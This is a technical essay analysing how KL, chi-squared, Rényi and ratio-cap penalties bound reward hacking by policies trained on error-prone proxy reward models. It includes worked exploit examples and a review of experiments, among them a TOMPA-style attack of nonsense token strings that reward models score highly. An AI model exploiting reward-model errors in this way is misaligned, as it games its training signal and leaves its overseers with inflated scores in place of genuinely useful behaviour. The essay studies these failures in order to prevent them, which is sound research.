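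| Ratio cap | The mean | a > 1 | All |

The divergences in the top row do worse than KL because their f grows at most linearly. Suppose a policy produces some exploit 1% of the time. As the exploit's probability under the base policy goes to zero, the policy's total variation from the base approaches only 0.01 and its forward KL only about 0.01005. The penalty for moving probability c/t above the threshold is then about c/t even when the rewards are normally distributed, so these penalties fail for any unbounded reward. Power divergences and Rényi divergences of order below 1 have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such orders may provide "complementary forms of tail control", but these divergences cannot bound the gain in an unbounded reward.

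A ratio cap prevents any output's probability from rising more than K-fold. Under this cap, the best policy for the proxy, called a quantilizer, samples from the top 1/K of the base policy's outputs, so its average proxy reward is finite whenever the base policy's is. For any harm that is never negative, the expected harm is also at most K times the base policy's, whatever the reward model's errors look like. A simple way to enforce a cap is to draw n answers from the base model and return the highest-scoring one, because this never makes an output more than n times as likely. Zhang and colleagues prove the corresponding bound for Rényi divergence, which is at most log n for this method at every order above 1.

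The disadvantage is that the cap limits good outputs as much as bad ones. With K = 100, a correct answer that the base model gives once in 10,000 attempts can rise to at most 1% of attempts.

Researchers in finance and insurance met a form of this problem earlier. They ask how large losses could be if the true distribution lies within some divergence of their estimated model. A policy near the base policy corresponds mathematically to an alternative model near the estimated one. *Incorporating fat tails in financial models using entropic divergence measures* (2012) describes KL's difficulty with Pareto, log-normal and Student's t distributions and proposes using a power of the density ratio instead.

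Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, calculate how heavy the worst-case tail can be. Within a chi-squared budget, a Pareto-type tail with index a can become as heavy as one with index a/2. For a divergence of order α, the worst-case index is a(α − 1)/α. An average is finite only when the index exceeds 1, so their result gives the same limit, a > α/(α − 1), by a different method.

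In *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, Deo (2025) treats this thickening of the tail as a defect of every divergence whose f grows like a power. If the reference has a heavy tail, the worst case within the budget is always of a larger order than the reference. Deo recommends an f that grows faster than any power, which excludes distributions with heavier tails than the reference. Such a penalty would lie between the power divergences and the ratio cap.

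A designer could also fit f to the tail. *What's in a ball?* (2015) constructs divergences this way. Its f depends on the reference distribution, and a separate parameter sets the heaviest power-law tail that the budget allows. But the designer then has to know the tail, and Birghila and colleagues call estimating tail indices "notoriously difficult". Choosing α has the same problem. A designer who picks chi-squared because a appears to be 2.5 has no protection if a is really 1.9.

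### Budgets and penalties come apart

All these limits are for a budget on the divergence. A budget on the Rényi divergence can be restated as a budget on the power divergence of the same order, because one is an increasing function of the other. The choice between them matters under a penalty, and the difference is large when the errors have heavy tails.

Consider the policy that produces only outputs scoring above t, in their original proportions. Every one of these outputs has density ratio 1/q, so the Rényi divergence is log(1/q) at every order, and so is the KL divergence. The policy's penalized reward is therefore at least

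t − β·log(1/q)

With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so this expression grows without limit for every β. A Rényi *penalty* of any order therefore fails for every heavy-tailed unbounded reward, even though a Rényi *budget* of order above 1 handles all Weibull tails.

For the Weibull tail with θ = ½ and t = 100, about one base output in 22,000 scores above 100. A policy that produces only these outputs gets a reward above 100, and its penalty is 10β under any Rényi penalty but about 11,000β under the chi-squared penalty itself.

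The logarithm in the KL penalty makes it vulnerable to heavy-tailed errors. Laidlaw and colleagues use a safer penalty, the square root of chi-squared. For a Pareto tail with index a, the penalty for producing only outputs above t grows like t^(a/2), which is faster than t when a is above 2. More generally, this penalty keeps the optimum finite at every positive strength if the errors have finite variance. Zhang and colleagues prove their guarantee for a Rényi budget but run their experiments with a Rényi penalty, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly. In those experiments, the finite range of the reward model's scores bounded the optimum.

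KL has a similar problem with exponential tails, the heaviest it can tolerate. If P(U > t) = e^(−t/b), a KL budget bounds the gain, but the KL-penalized objective has no maximum when β is below b.

### A bound on proxy reward

The guarantee that Zhang and colleagues prove covers sub-Weibull rewards, whose tails are no heavier than some Weibull tail. A parameter θ describes the shape of the tail and C its scale. Specifically, C is the smallest K for which the base-policy average of exp((|U − μ|/K)^θ) is at most 2. For any policy and any order α above 1,

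E[U] − E₀[U] ≤ C·(2^(1/θ)·[D_α + c_(α,θ)]^(1/θ) + 2)

where D_α is the Rényi divergence and c_(α,θ) is a constant. The theorem assumes nothing about true reward and concludes nothing about it. It limits how much the proxy can inflate, and Pareto tails are outside its scope.

The bound does not shrink to zero with the budget, because the constants c_(α,θ) and 2 remain when D_α is zero. It is therefore positive even for a policy identical to the base policy, which gains nothing. For θ = ½ and α = 2, the proof requires an auxiliary number A of at least 9,216, so c_(α,θ) = log(1 + A) is at least about 9.13. At zero divergence, the bound is then at least (4 × 9.13² + 2)C, or about 335C.

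If the reward exactly follows the Weibull distribution with θ = ½, its average is 2, its standard deviation is about 4.5 and C is about 5. The theorem's upper bound on the gain is then about 1,700 for a policy at zero divergence and about 2,000 with a Rényi budget of 1.

This looseness comes from the proof. A Weibull reward has a finite variance, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E[U] − E₀[U] ≤ SD(U)·√(2D)

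where D is the chi-squared divergence with the ½. A Rényi budget of 1 at order 2 makes 2D equal to e − 1, so the gain is at most about 5.9. This bound does go to zero with the budget.

For large budgets, though, Zhang and colleagues' bound grows at the right rate. The policy that produces only outputs with reward above t has Rényi divergence t^θ, so a budget of ε allows an average reward of at least ε^(1/θ), the same power as in their bound. They leave open whether their constants and exponents are sharp, and this example shows that the exponent cannot be improved for Weibull tails.

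### A bound on true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues bound the quantity a designer cares about. Let r again be the positive correlation between U and V under the base policy, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence without the ½. Then for every policy that produces only outputs the base policy can produce,

(E[V] − E₀[V])/SD(V) ≥ (1/r)·[(E[U] − E₀[U])/SD(U) − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

where both standard deviations are under the base policy. To prove it, rescale U and V to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, and subtract r times the rescaled V from the rescaled U. What is left is the part of the proxy that true reward does not linearly explain, and its variance is 1 − r². By Cauchy–Schwarz, a policy cannot raise the average of this part by more than √((1 − r²)·χ²). The rest of the proxy gain must come from V.

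The theorem does not require the error to be independent of true reward, an assumption that Kwa and colleagues need for their positive results but consider unrealistic. It does require finite variances, because the correlation is undefined without them, so it has the same tail limit as chi-squared.

The right-hand side is zero for the base policy, so a policy that maximizes it has at least the base policy's true reward and cannot count as reward hacking in their sense. In practice this means penalizing the square root of χ² with a weight of SD(U)·√(1 − r²), and the guarantee no longer holds with a smaller weight.

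The proxy gain is at most SD(U)·√χ², so the theorem can guarantee a gain in true reward of at most (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times √χ², in standard deviations of V. At χ² = 1, this is 0.5 standard deviations when r = 0.8 and 0.15 when r = 0.3. On a single prompt, the chi-squared optimum reaches both bounds as long as the cutoff has not removed any outputs. Its actual gain in true reward is then r·√χ², so at χ² = 1 and r = 0.8 the theorem guarantees 0.5 standard deviations when the actual gain is 0.8.

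With many prompts, the bound can be useless even when improvement is possible. Laidlaw and colleagues construct an example in which a better policy exists, by both the proxy and the true reward, yet the bound's right-hand side is never positive. In their example, part of the variation in proxy reward comes from the situation the policy is in, which the policy can't influence. Similarly, some prompts earn a language model higher scores than others, which increases SD(U) but gives the policy nothing to exploit. Applying the theorem to each prompt separately removes the problem, but then a designer needs the correlation on each prompt.

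For agents that act over many steps, it matters which distributions the penalty compares. The theorem uses the divergence between occupancy measures, which record how often each policy reaches each combination of situation and action. For a model that writes a single answer, this is the same as the divergence between the two distributions of answers. For an agent, it differs from the divergence of each action from the base policy, because small changes in behavior can add up and lead to very different situations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no f-divergence applied action by action can give a general guarantee. For any r strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy raises the penalized objective and lowers the true reward.

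### When a finite bound is too large

Skeptics reply that a finite bound may be too large to help. For a Pareto tail with a = 2.01, just inside the chi-squared limit, the average reward is about 2 and the standard deviation about 14. A chi-squared budget of ½ allows a policy to raise the average from 2 to 16, and the policy whose density ratio increases linearly with the score achieves this. If the high scores are errors, the bound offers little protection, although a smaller budget would reduce the gain in proportion to the budget's square root.

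A ratio cap has the same difficulty with heavier tails. With a = 1.5 and K = 100, the average rises from 3 to about 65.

Orders close to 1 are weaker still. At order 2, the bound on the gain involves the square root of the reward's second moment, which is about 4.9 for the Weibull reward with θ = ½. At order 1.1, it involves the 11th root of the 11th moment, which is about 82 for the same reward. Every order above 1 tolerates Weibull tails, but at order 1.1 this may not help at any budget a designer would use.

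By the same reasoning, KL's failure is less absolute than the theorem implies, because real scores have a maximum. Suppose the reward has a Pareto tail with a = 3 and the designer clips it at 100, so that one base output in a million has the highest score. Raising the average by 15 through those outputs alone requires producing them about 15% of the time, which gives a KL divergence of about 1.7. If the designer clips at 10,000 instead, the same gain requires a KL divergence of only about 0.03. A gain of 15 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 150, wherever the designer clips. The advantage of chi-squared over KL therefore depends on how far the heavy tail extends before scores reach their maximum.

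It also depends on whether training can find the highest-scoring outputs. With clipping at 10,000, only one base output in a trillion has the highest score, so a training run is unlikely to sample one by chance. It would have to reach them through intermediate outputs that already score well, or through a policy that had learned what the reward model scores highly.

Clipping the reward can also handle heavy tails, without a new divergence. Kwa and colleagues note a drawback when the true reward is heavy-tailed, as with a trading agent whose profits come mostly from a few large wins. An agent trained on clipped profits has no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond the clipping limits. A higher-order penalty has a milder form of this drawback, since it discourages a policy from concentrating on rare outputs even if their high scores are genuine.

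Finally, rare outputs make the penalty weight hard to set. To apply Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem, a designer could estimate r, the correlation between proxy and true reward, by asking people to rate a sample of the base policy's outputs. Suppose the ordinary outputs have a proxy standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with true reward, but one output in a million is an exploit that scores 1,000 above average on the proxy and has average true reward. The exploit doubles the proxy's variance and lowers the correlation to about 0.57. A sample of 10,000 outputs has only a 1% chance of containing it. From the other 99% of samples, the designer would calculate a penalty weight of 0.6, when the theorem requires about 1.17.

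## Can a different penalty raise the best true reward?

A designer who can tune β cares most about the peak true reward. The single-exploit example has no good output, so it can't be used to compare peaks. When a good output is added, the peaks under KL and chi-squared are very different.

### An example with something to gain

Suppose the base policy answers a prompt in three ways:

| Answer | Base probability | Proxy reward U | True reward V |
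|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.000001 | 10 | −10 |
| Useless | the rest | 0 | 0 |

The base policy's average true reward is just under 0.1, and a policy that always gave the good answer would earn 1.

Under KL, each answer's new probability is proportional to its base probability times e^(U/β). At β = 1.34, the weights are 0.1 × 2.11 for the good answer, 0.000001 × 1,742 for the exploit and 0.9 for the useless answer. Dividing by their sum, about 1.113, gives the good answer a probability of 19% and the exploit 0.16%. The policy's true reward is then about 0.190 − 0.016 = 0.174, the highest for any β.

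With the chi-squared penalty, the density ratio is 1 + (U − 0.10001)/β as long as β is at least 0.10001. At β = 0.10001, the useless answer's ratio reaches zero, and the policy gives the good answer 99.99% of the time and the exploit 0.01% of the time, for a true reward of 0.999.

| β | True reward under KL | True reward under chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.153 | 0.145 |
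| 1.34 | 0.174 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.190 |
| 0.5 | −9.96 | 0.280 |
| 0.1 | −10 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | −10 | 0.990 |
| 0.001 | −10 | 0.901 |
| 0.0001 | −10 | 0.010 |

As β decreases, true reward falls below the base policy's at β ≈ 1.05 with the KL penalty and at β ≈ 0.00011 with the chi-squared penalty. With both penalties, it reaches −10 as β approaches 0, as the skeptics' limiting argument implies. But the chi-squared penalty produces a nearly perfect policy before that point, while the KL penalty never comes close to producing one.

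### Why the peaks differ

The exploit scores ten times as much as the good answer, so under KL, if training multiplies the odds of the good answer against the useless one by k, it multiplies the odds of the exploit against the useless one by k¹⁰. True reward peaks when k is only 2.1. The good answer would become as likely as the useless one only at k = 9, where the exploit's odds would have grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion, more than enough to offset its base probability of one in a million.

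Under a chi-squared penalty, once the useless answer's ratio reaches zero, the other answers' ratios are proportional to their scores, so the exploit's ratio is only 10 times the good answer's. For a power divergence of order α, the factor becomes 10^(1/(α−1)). This factor is 100 at order 1.5, where the peak true reward is about 0.989, and 100,000 at order 1.2, where the peak is only about 0.46. The peak is 0.9997 at order 3 and 0.9999 with a ratio cap of 10.

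The slope formula from the discussion of weak penalties also explains this result. Under KL, the slope is the covariance of U and V over the current policy's outputs, which is 0.0899 at the base policy. By the KL peak, the exploit makes up only 0.16% of outputs, but each one contributes 10 × (−10) = −100 to the average of U·V. These outputs almost cancel the contribution of the good answers, and the covariance falls to zero.

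Under chi-squared, the slope is constant until the cutoff, so for every β above 0.10001,

E[V] = E₀[V] + Cov(U, V)/β = 0.09999 + 0.0899/β

The exploit affects this covariance only through its base probability, so it lowers the covariance by about 0.0001. Once the useless answer is gone, only the good answer and the exploit remain. The covariance across these two answers is negative, so true reward declines roughly as 1 − 0.0001/β.

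This identity also shows how tight a guarantee can be. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen Laidlaw and colleagues' lower bound on true reward. Let z be the gain in proxy reward, measured in standard deviations under the base policy, and let r and χ² be as before. Then

(E[V] − E₀[V])/SD(V) ≥ r·z − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − z²)

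The right-hand side is the lowest true reward, relative to the base policy, that the policy could have if the true reward has correlation r with the proxy. When the density ratio is linear in the proxy reward, χ² equals z², so the second term vanishes and the bound becomes r·z, which is the covariance identity in different units. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the bound guarantees the chi-squared optimum 0.8 standard deviations, the amount that policy achieves, while Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem guarantees 0.5.

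In the three-answer example, the correlation r between the proxy and true reward under the base policy is about 0.998, yet true reward under the KL penalty peaks at only 0.174.

### Setting β badly

With the KL penalty, the true reward stays within 10% of its peak for β between about 1.15 and 1.9. With the chi-squared penalty, it stays within 10% of its own peak for β between about 0.001 and 0.11, a range of more than a hundredfold. Halving the best β for KL gives a true reward of about −6.8, and dividing it by ten gives −10. Dividing the best β for chi-squared by ten lowers the true reward by about 1%.

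The contrast is less extreme for a trainer who adjusts β to hold the divergence near a target. True reward under the KL penalty peaks at 0.174, where the KL divergence is about 0.046. Doubling that target lowers true reward to about 0.156, and multiplying it by ten lowers it to about −0.16. Multiplying the best chi-squared target by ten gives a true reward of about 0.90. Using a target instead of a fixed β makes true reward under KL much less sensitive to a poor setting, but it doesn't raise the peak, because both methods reach the same policies.

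A χ² penalty still requires a sensible choice of β. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem prescribes a weight of about 0.02 here for the square root of χ². A policy that maximizes the proxy under this penalty earns a true reward of about 0.983, so the theorem's recommendation works well if the designer knows r.

As before, though, a sample of base outputs usually won't include the exploit. U and V are equal on every other output, so from such a sample the designer would estimate a correlation of 1, set the penalty weight to zero and get a policy that always produces the exploit. To be safe, the designer has to allow for errors that don't appear in the sample.

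### Changing the numbers

A skeptic can object that the example is built to suit chi-squared, since the exploit is extremely rare and its score only moderately high. Making the exploit more common while keeping its rewards the same gives these peaks:

| Exploit's base probability | Base true reward | Peak under KL | Peak under chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.100 | 0.174 | 0.999 |
| 0.00001 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.989 |
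| 0.0001 | 0.099 | 0.113 | 0.891 |
| 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The covariance between proxy and true reward under the base policy is negative when the exploit's base probability exceeds about 1 in 1,100. Above that probability, true reward falls from the first step under both KL and chi-squared, and the best policy for either penalty is the base policy.

At one in a thousand, a steeper penalty can still help. Under a divergence of order 3, true reward first dips by less than 0.0001, because all smooth divergences behave alike near the base policy, and then climbs to about 0.66. With a ratio cap of 10, it reaches 0.89. A negative covariance therefore rules out an initial improvement but not a later one.

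At one in a hundred, no f-divergence can help. The good answer adds 0.1 times its density ratio to true reward, and the exploit subtracts 0.1 times its own ratio. Since the exploit scores higher, its ratio is at least as large, so true reward cannot rise above its base value of zero. Only a reward that scores the exploit lower would help here.

If the exploit's probability instead stays at one in a million and its proxy reward rises to 100,000, the covariance is about −0.92, and both penalties again fail from the first step. Under KL, true reward is negative at every β below about 10,900, and at that value the penalty is still far too strong for the good answer to gain anything. Under chi-squared, true reward has fallen to 0.008 by β = 10.

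A ratio cap of 10 still gives 0.9999, because the result depends only on the ranking of the scores. The exploit already ranked first when it scored 10, so raising its score further doesn't change the result.

Best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of n answers from the base model, has the same advantage. In this example its true reward peaks at about 0.9989 with n = 87, whether the exploit scores 10 or 100,000, and stays above the base policy's until n is about 85,000. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result: if two situations differ only in the true reward of the top-scoring fraction δ of outputs, best-of-n's average true reward differs between them by at most n·δ times the range of true reward. Here the range is 11, so at n = 87 the exploit can lower the average true reward by at most 0.00096.

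Gui and colleagues also prove that if true reward rises and then falls with the proxy's ranking, as it does here, true reward under best-of-n has a single peak as n increases. A designer could then stop at the first n where true reward declines. This again requires true-reward labels, and no finite sample can show that true reward will keep rising for n larger than the sample.

Related evidence suggests that chi-squared is not the best alternative to KL. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that, judged by how often a policy's answers win comparisons, sampling from the top-scoring fraction of outputs can do much better than a chi-squared-regularized version of best-of-n.

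### When the error comes from missing data

So far the proxy's errors have been fixed in advance. Huang and colleagues argue that chi-squared also has an advantage when the errors come from too little data. They compare their method, χPO, with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers without fitting a separate reward model. In their setting, DPO is equivalent to fitting a reward model to the choices and then applying the KL formula to its scores. χPO replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty plus a KL term.

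Their example has one prompt with four possible answers and a dataset of n comparisons between answers from the base policy.

| Answer | Base probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Rare and good | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and bad | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| Useless | (n − 2)/(2n) | 0 | 0 |

The learner knows that one of the two rare answers earns 1 and the other earns 0, but not which. With probability about 13%, neither rare answer appears in the data. Both possible reward functions then fit the data equally well, and in the worst case the learner picks the wrong one. No method can be expected to find the rare good answer from such data, so Huang and colleagues compare each method with always giving the safe answer, which earns ½.

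Huang and colleagues show that KL loses a constant amount of true reward whenever β is at most 1/(2 log n). With n = 10,000, this limit is about 0.054, where the policy gives the rare bad answer about half the time and loses about 0.25. On this prompt alone, though, a larger β removes most of the loss. At β = 1/log n, or about 0.11, KL loses only about 0.01. That loss is still about thirty times the best loss under χPO's mixed penalty, but it shrinks as 1/√n, the rate their theorem guarantees for χPO.

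The paper rules out this escape by adding a second prompt, on which the learned reward is correct but the possible gain is small. The safe answer earns log 2/(2 log n), about 0.038 at n = 10,000 comparisons, and all other answers earn 0. A β large enough to protect the policy on the first prompt keeps it from learning much on the second. If the two prompts are equally common, KL with its best β loses about 0.013 on average, against about 0.0013 for the mixed penalty. With a million comparisons, KL's loss falls only by about half, while the mixed penalty's falls by a factor of about 40.

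The mixed penalty can serve both prompts with a single β, because the rare bad answer's weight grows only about linearly with 1/β.

### What the theorem guarantees

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO is, in their words, "provably robust to overoptimization". The main idea is easiest to see for a plain chi-squared penalty. Let σ be the root-mean-square error of the proxy under the base policy, so that σ² = E₀[X²]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy at chi-squared divergence D (with the ½) from the base policy has an average error of at most σ·√(1 + 2D). The harm from errors grows with the square root of D, and the penalty grows with D itself. The errors can therefore outweigh the penalty by only a limited amount:

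σ·√(1 + 2D) − β·D ≤ σ²/(2β) + β/2

Now compare the trained policy π with any other policy π*, at divergence D* from the base policy. Since π maximizes the penalized proxy reward, it follows that

E_π[V] ≥ E_π*[V] − σ·√(1 + 2D*) − β·(D* + ½) − σ²/(2β)

The first deduction accounts for errors on the outputs of π*, the second for the penalty on π* for diverging from the base policy, and the last for the harm from exploits, which grows as β shrinks.

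In the three-answer example, σ is 0.02. Let π* be the policy that always gives the good answer, for which D* is 4.5. The good answer has no error, so the first deduction is zero and the guarantee is 1 − 5β − 0.0002/β. It is highest at β ≈ 0.0063, where it equals 0.937 and the chi-squared policy's actual reward is 0.984. KL has no comparable guarantee in terms of σ, because its reward peaks at 0.174 with the same σ.

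The skeptic's changes raise σ sharply, to 2 when the exploit's base probability is one in a hundred and to about 100 when the exploit scores 100,000. In both cases the guarantee is negative at every β, so it is not useful. Chi-squared is robust when the mean squared error over the base policy's outputs is small, even if the errors on a few rare outputs are enormous.

The inequality also limits the damage from a badly chosen β. The sum of the three deductions is smallest at β = σ/√(1 + 2D*), and it is about three times as large when β is ten times too high or too low. In Huang and colleagues' summarization experiment, χPO also tolerated a smaller β better than DPO did.

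Their Theorem 3.1 combines this argument with a bound on how quickly σ shrinks as the data grows. If the designer tunes β for a comparison policy π*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the trained policy falls short of π* by at most a constant times

V_max · e^(2·R_max) · √(C·log(|Π|/δ)/n)

where n is the number of comparisons, C is 1 + 2D*, |Π| is the number of policies the method chooses among, R_max is the highest possible true reward, and V_max bounds the range of the rewards that those policies imply. For a fixed β the bound has the same three parts as the inequality above.

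The theorem assumes that people choose between two answers with odds that depend exponentially on the difference in true reward, and that true reward lies between 0 and R_max. It also assumes that the set of candidate policies contains the best policy for the true reward under the mixed penalty, which amounts to assuming the reward model could represent the true reward exactly.

The theorem depends heavily on this last assumption, called realizability. It means that the proxy's errors come from a shortage of data and vanish as n grows. A reward model with errors that more data cannot fix does not meet this assumption, and its σ stops shrinking at some point. The theorem also defines the true reward as whatever reward explains people's choices. If the people comparing answers consistently prefer a persuasive wrong answer, that answer has a high "true" reward, and the theorem gives no protection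 against it.

"Robust to overoptimization" here means that the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy the data covers well. Since the base policy is one of these (its C is 1), training cannot make the model much worse. True reward can still fall as β decreases. In the three-answer example, it starts to fall at β ≈ 0.1 under the chi-squared penalty, and the last term of the bound grows without limit as β goes to zero.

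*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) studies a method that selects among sampled answers with a chi-squared penalty. For any fixed β, the method's guarantee holds however much computation it uses, while plain best-of-n can overoptimize as n grows. Lowering β weakens the guarantee.

The theorem guarantees little about rare good answers. If the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a policy that always solves it has C = 1,000,000. Matching that policy takes 100,000 times as much data as matching the policy that always gives the good answer in the three-answer example.

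The factor e^(2·R_max) is also a serious practical limit. The required number of comparisons grows with e^(4·R_max), so raising the highest possible reward from 1 to 10 multiplies that number by more than 10¹⁵. Huang and colleagues say this dependence comes from the model of human choice. When one answer is far better than another, people choose it almost every time, so their choices give little information about how much better it is.

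The best β depends on quantities the designer does not know, and Huang and colleagues say it is "unclear" how to choose it from data. Their fallback sets β in proportion to 1/√n. The bound on the loss then grows with C instead of √C, which makes it about three times as large when C = 10.

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner needs no assumption about how well the data covers the best policy when f is strongly convex, as it is for chi-squared but not for KL. The paper evaluates the learned policy by the penalized objective, E[V] − β·D, rather than by true reward alone, so it compares that policy against one that the penalty already keeps close to the base policy. The result therefore doesn't imply that the learned policy has a high true reward.

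Zhao and colleagues also obtain a guarantee for KL that requires good coverage of only the best policy. Their method first lowers each answer's estimated reward according to how uncertain the estimate is, then applies the ordinary KL penalty. A designer who can measure this uncertainty can therefore correct the reward and keep KL. The chi-squared penalty instead uses an answer's rarity under the base policy as a proxy for the uncertainty.

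## What have experiments comparing penalties found?

Only experiments can show whether real reward models behave like the three-answer example. Zhang et al., Huang et al. and Laidlaw et al. have all trained language models under KL and under a steeper penalty, but only Laidlaw et al. tuned each penalty over a wide range of strengths.

### Penalty strength as early stopping

Earlier work varied the strength of the KL penalty but not the type of divergence. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton plotted gold reward against the policy's KL distance from the base policy for several penalty strengths. A stronger penalty kept the policy closer to the base, but all the runs followed roughly the same curve. At a given distance, the penalty raised proxy reward without measurably raising gold reward. Strengthening the penalty therefore had about the same effect as stopping an unpenalized run early, though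 they warned that the result might be sensitive to training settings.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found similar curves for DPO and related methods. The methods use different losses to fit people's choices, but all of them compute the loss from the logarithm of the density ratio, as a KL penalty implies.

These results support a version of the relabelling claim: changing the strength of a KL penalty, or the length of a run, only changes how far the policy moves along one curve. They don't show whether a chi-squared run would follow the same curve. If it did, the skeptics would be right in practice, even though the two penalties have different optimal policies in theory.

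### Heavy-tailed rewards at one penalty strength

Zhang and colleagues tried the most divergences. They fine-tuned the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B on dialogues, then trained it with a 0.5-billion-parameter proxy reward model. A stronger 1.7-billion-parameter reward model, not used in training, provided the gold reward. They tested Rényi penalties of every whole-number order from 1 (KL) to 10, all with β = 1, and trained for up to 1,500 steps.

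Common reward models tend to look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the experiment used artificially heavier tails. The proxy score was standardized, and its size was raised to a power κ of 1, 6, 8 or 10 while its sign was kept. This preserves the ranking of the answers but stretches the extremes. At κ = 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004.

Gold reward collapsed under KL once κ was above 1 and typically levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. Proponents of Rényi penalties predict this pattern, but it is hard to interpret because β was fixed.

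Near the base policy, with density ratios of 1 + δ, the Rényi divergence of order α is about (α/2)·E₀[δ²], while KL is about ½·E₀[δ²]. So for small steps, order 10 at β = 1 acts like KL at β = 10, and raising the order from 1 to 10 at fixed β also makes the penalty ten times stronger.

For larger changes to a policy, the divergences differ in shape as well as strength. The table gives the penalty at β = 1 for two changes. In both, all other answers keep their relative proportions.

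| Change | KL | Rényi, order 2 | Rényi, order 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common answer rises from 10% to 50% | 0.51 | 1.02 | 1.53 |
| A one-in-a-million exploit rises to 1% | 0.082 | 4.6 | 8.7 |

Going from KL to order 2 doubles the penalty for the ordinary improvement and multiplies the penalty for the exploit by 56. Setting β to 2 with KL would also double the first penalty, but no choice of β would raise the two penalties by different factors. Because Zhang and colleagues ran KL at only one strength, their results cannot separate the effect of a stronger penalty from that of a different shape.

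The fixed β also leaves it unclear which penalty reaches the highest gold reward. Gold reward under KL rose before it fell, so a KL run with a larger β, or one that stopped earlier, might have ended near that peak. Settling the question would require comparing the KL peak with the plateau at each higher order. Zhang and colleagues base their conclusion on the shapes of the curves, but gold reward can peak higher under KL even if it later collapses.

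### Did the extreme scores reach the policy?

Raising scores to a power κ changes their scale as well as their tail. If the standardized scores are roughly normal, their standard deviation afterward is about 100 at κ = 6, 1,400 at κ = 8 and 26,000 at κ = 10. With β still at 1, every penalty becomes weaker relative to the reward by the same factor.

At κ = 8, an answer three standard deviations above average earns a reward of 3⁸ = 6,561. About one base answer in 740 scores at least that high. A policy that gave only such answers would have a Rényi divergence of log 740, about 6.6, at every order, including KL. The penalized objective therefore overwhelmingly favors that policy at every order. If higher orders levelled off, the training procedure is probably the reason, because the optimum of the objective cannot explain it.

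One candidate is the length of the runs. Another is the training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer relative to the other answers sampled for the same prompt. Standard GRPO also divides each relative score by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so with four answers per prompt, as here, the resulting advantage can't exceed 1.5, however extreme the raw score.

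If the trainer kept this step and applied the penalty separately, the reward's effect on the policy was similar in magnitude to the penalties in the table above. A penalty of 4.6 would then prevent an exploit that a penalty of 0.082 would not. But in that case the extreme scores never reached the policy at full size, and the experiment mostly tested penalty strength. If the trainer skipped the step, β = 1 was far too weak at every order.

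The numerical check on the tails also has a weakness, because it mostly reflects very low rewards, while exploits depend on very high ones. Zhang and colleagues compare the average of e^(tr), where r is the reward, before and after the transform. They report a rise from 1.8 to about 5.8 million for the KL run at κ = 8, but they calculate it at t = −0.4, where very low rewards dominate the average.

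These runs also don't test the tail limit. If the original scores are light-tailed like a normal distribution, the transformed scores have tails like a Weibull distribution with θ = 2/κ, between ⅕ and ⅓. Under a fixed divergence budget, every order above 1 can handle such tails, so no order from 2 to 10 should fail because of them. Power-law errors could reveal differences between the orders. With a Pareto index of 1.5, for example, a budget on order 2 fails but a budget on order 4 works.

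A robustness check in the appendix adds random Weibull noise to the reward, and the curves are stable for orders 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The check has no KL run for comparison. The noise also averages zero for every answer, so a policy can't raise its average reward by exploiting it. The check therefore mainly shows that training under higher orders tolerates noisy rewards.

### An attack on the reward model

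Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment without altering the reward. They followed TOMPA, an attack that searches for token strings that a reward model scores highly even when they make no sense as text. They fed the token IDs of answers from the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, directly into an 8-billion-parameter reward model that uses a different vocabulary. A separate reward model provided the gold reward by scoring the decoded text. Neither reward model received the prompt.

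With β = 1, the gold reward under KL training again rose and then fell as the target reward increased. At orders 2 and 4, both rewards rose together and then flattened, and the distribution of target rewards had a lighter upper tail.

This is better evidence than the power transform provides, because the extreme scores come from a real weakness in a real reward model. However, it compares only one strength of KL with two stronger penalties. The gold reward is also a rough measure here, because its model isn't given the question and can only score whether a text looks like a good answer to some question.

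### Summaries with and without a chi-squared term

Huang and colleagues compared DPO with χPO on summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset). Both methods started from the same one-billion-parameter Pythia model and used the same settings except those specific to each method. GPT-4o judged whether each model's summaries beat a baseline. The table gives win rates in percent, with standard errors over three runs.

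| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
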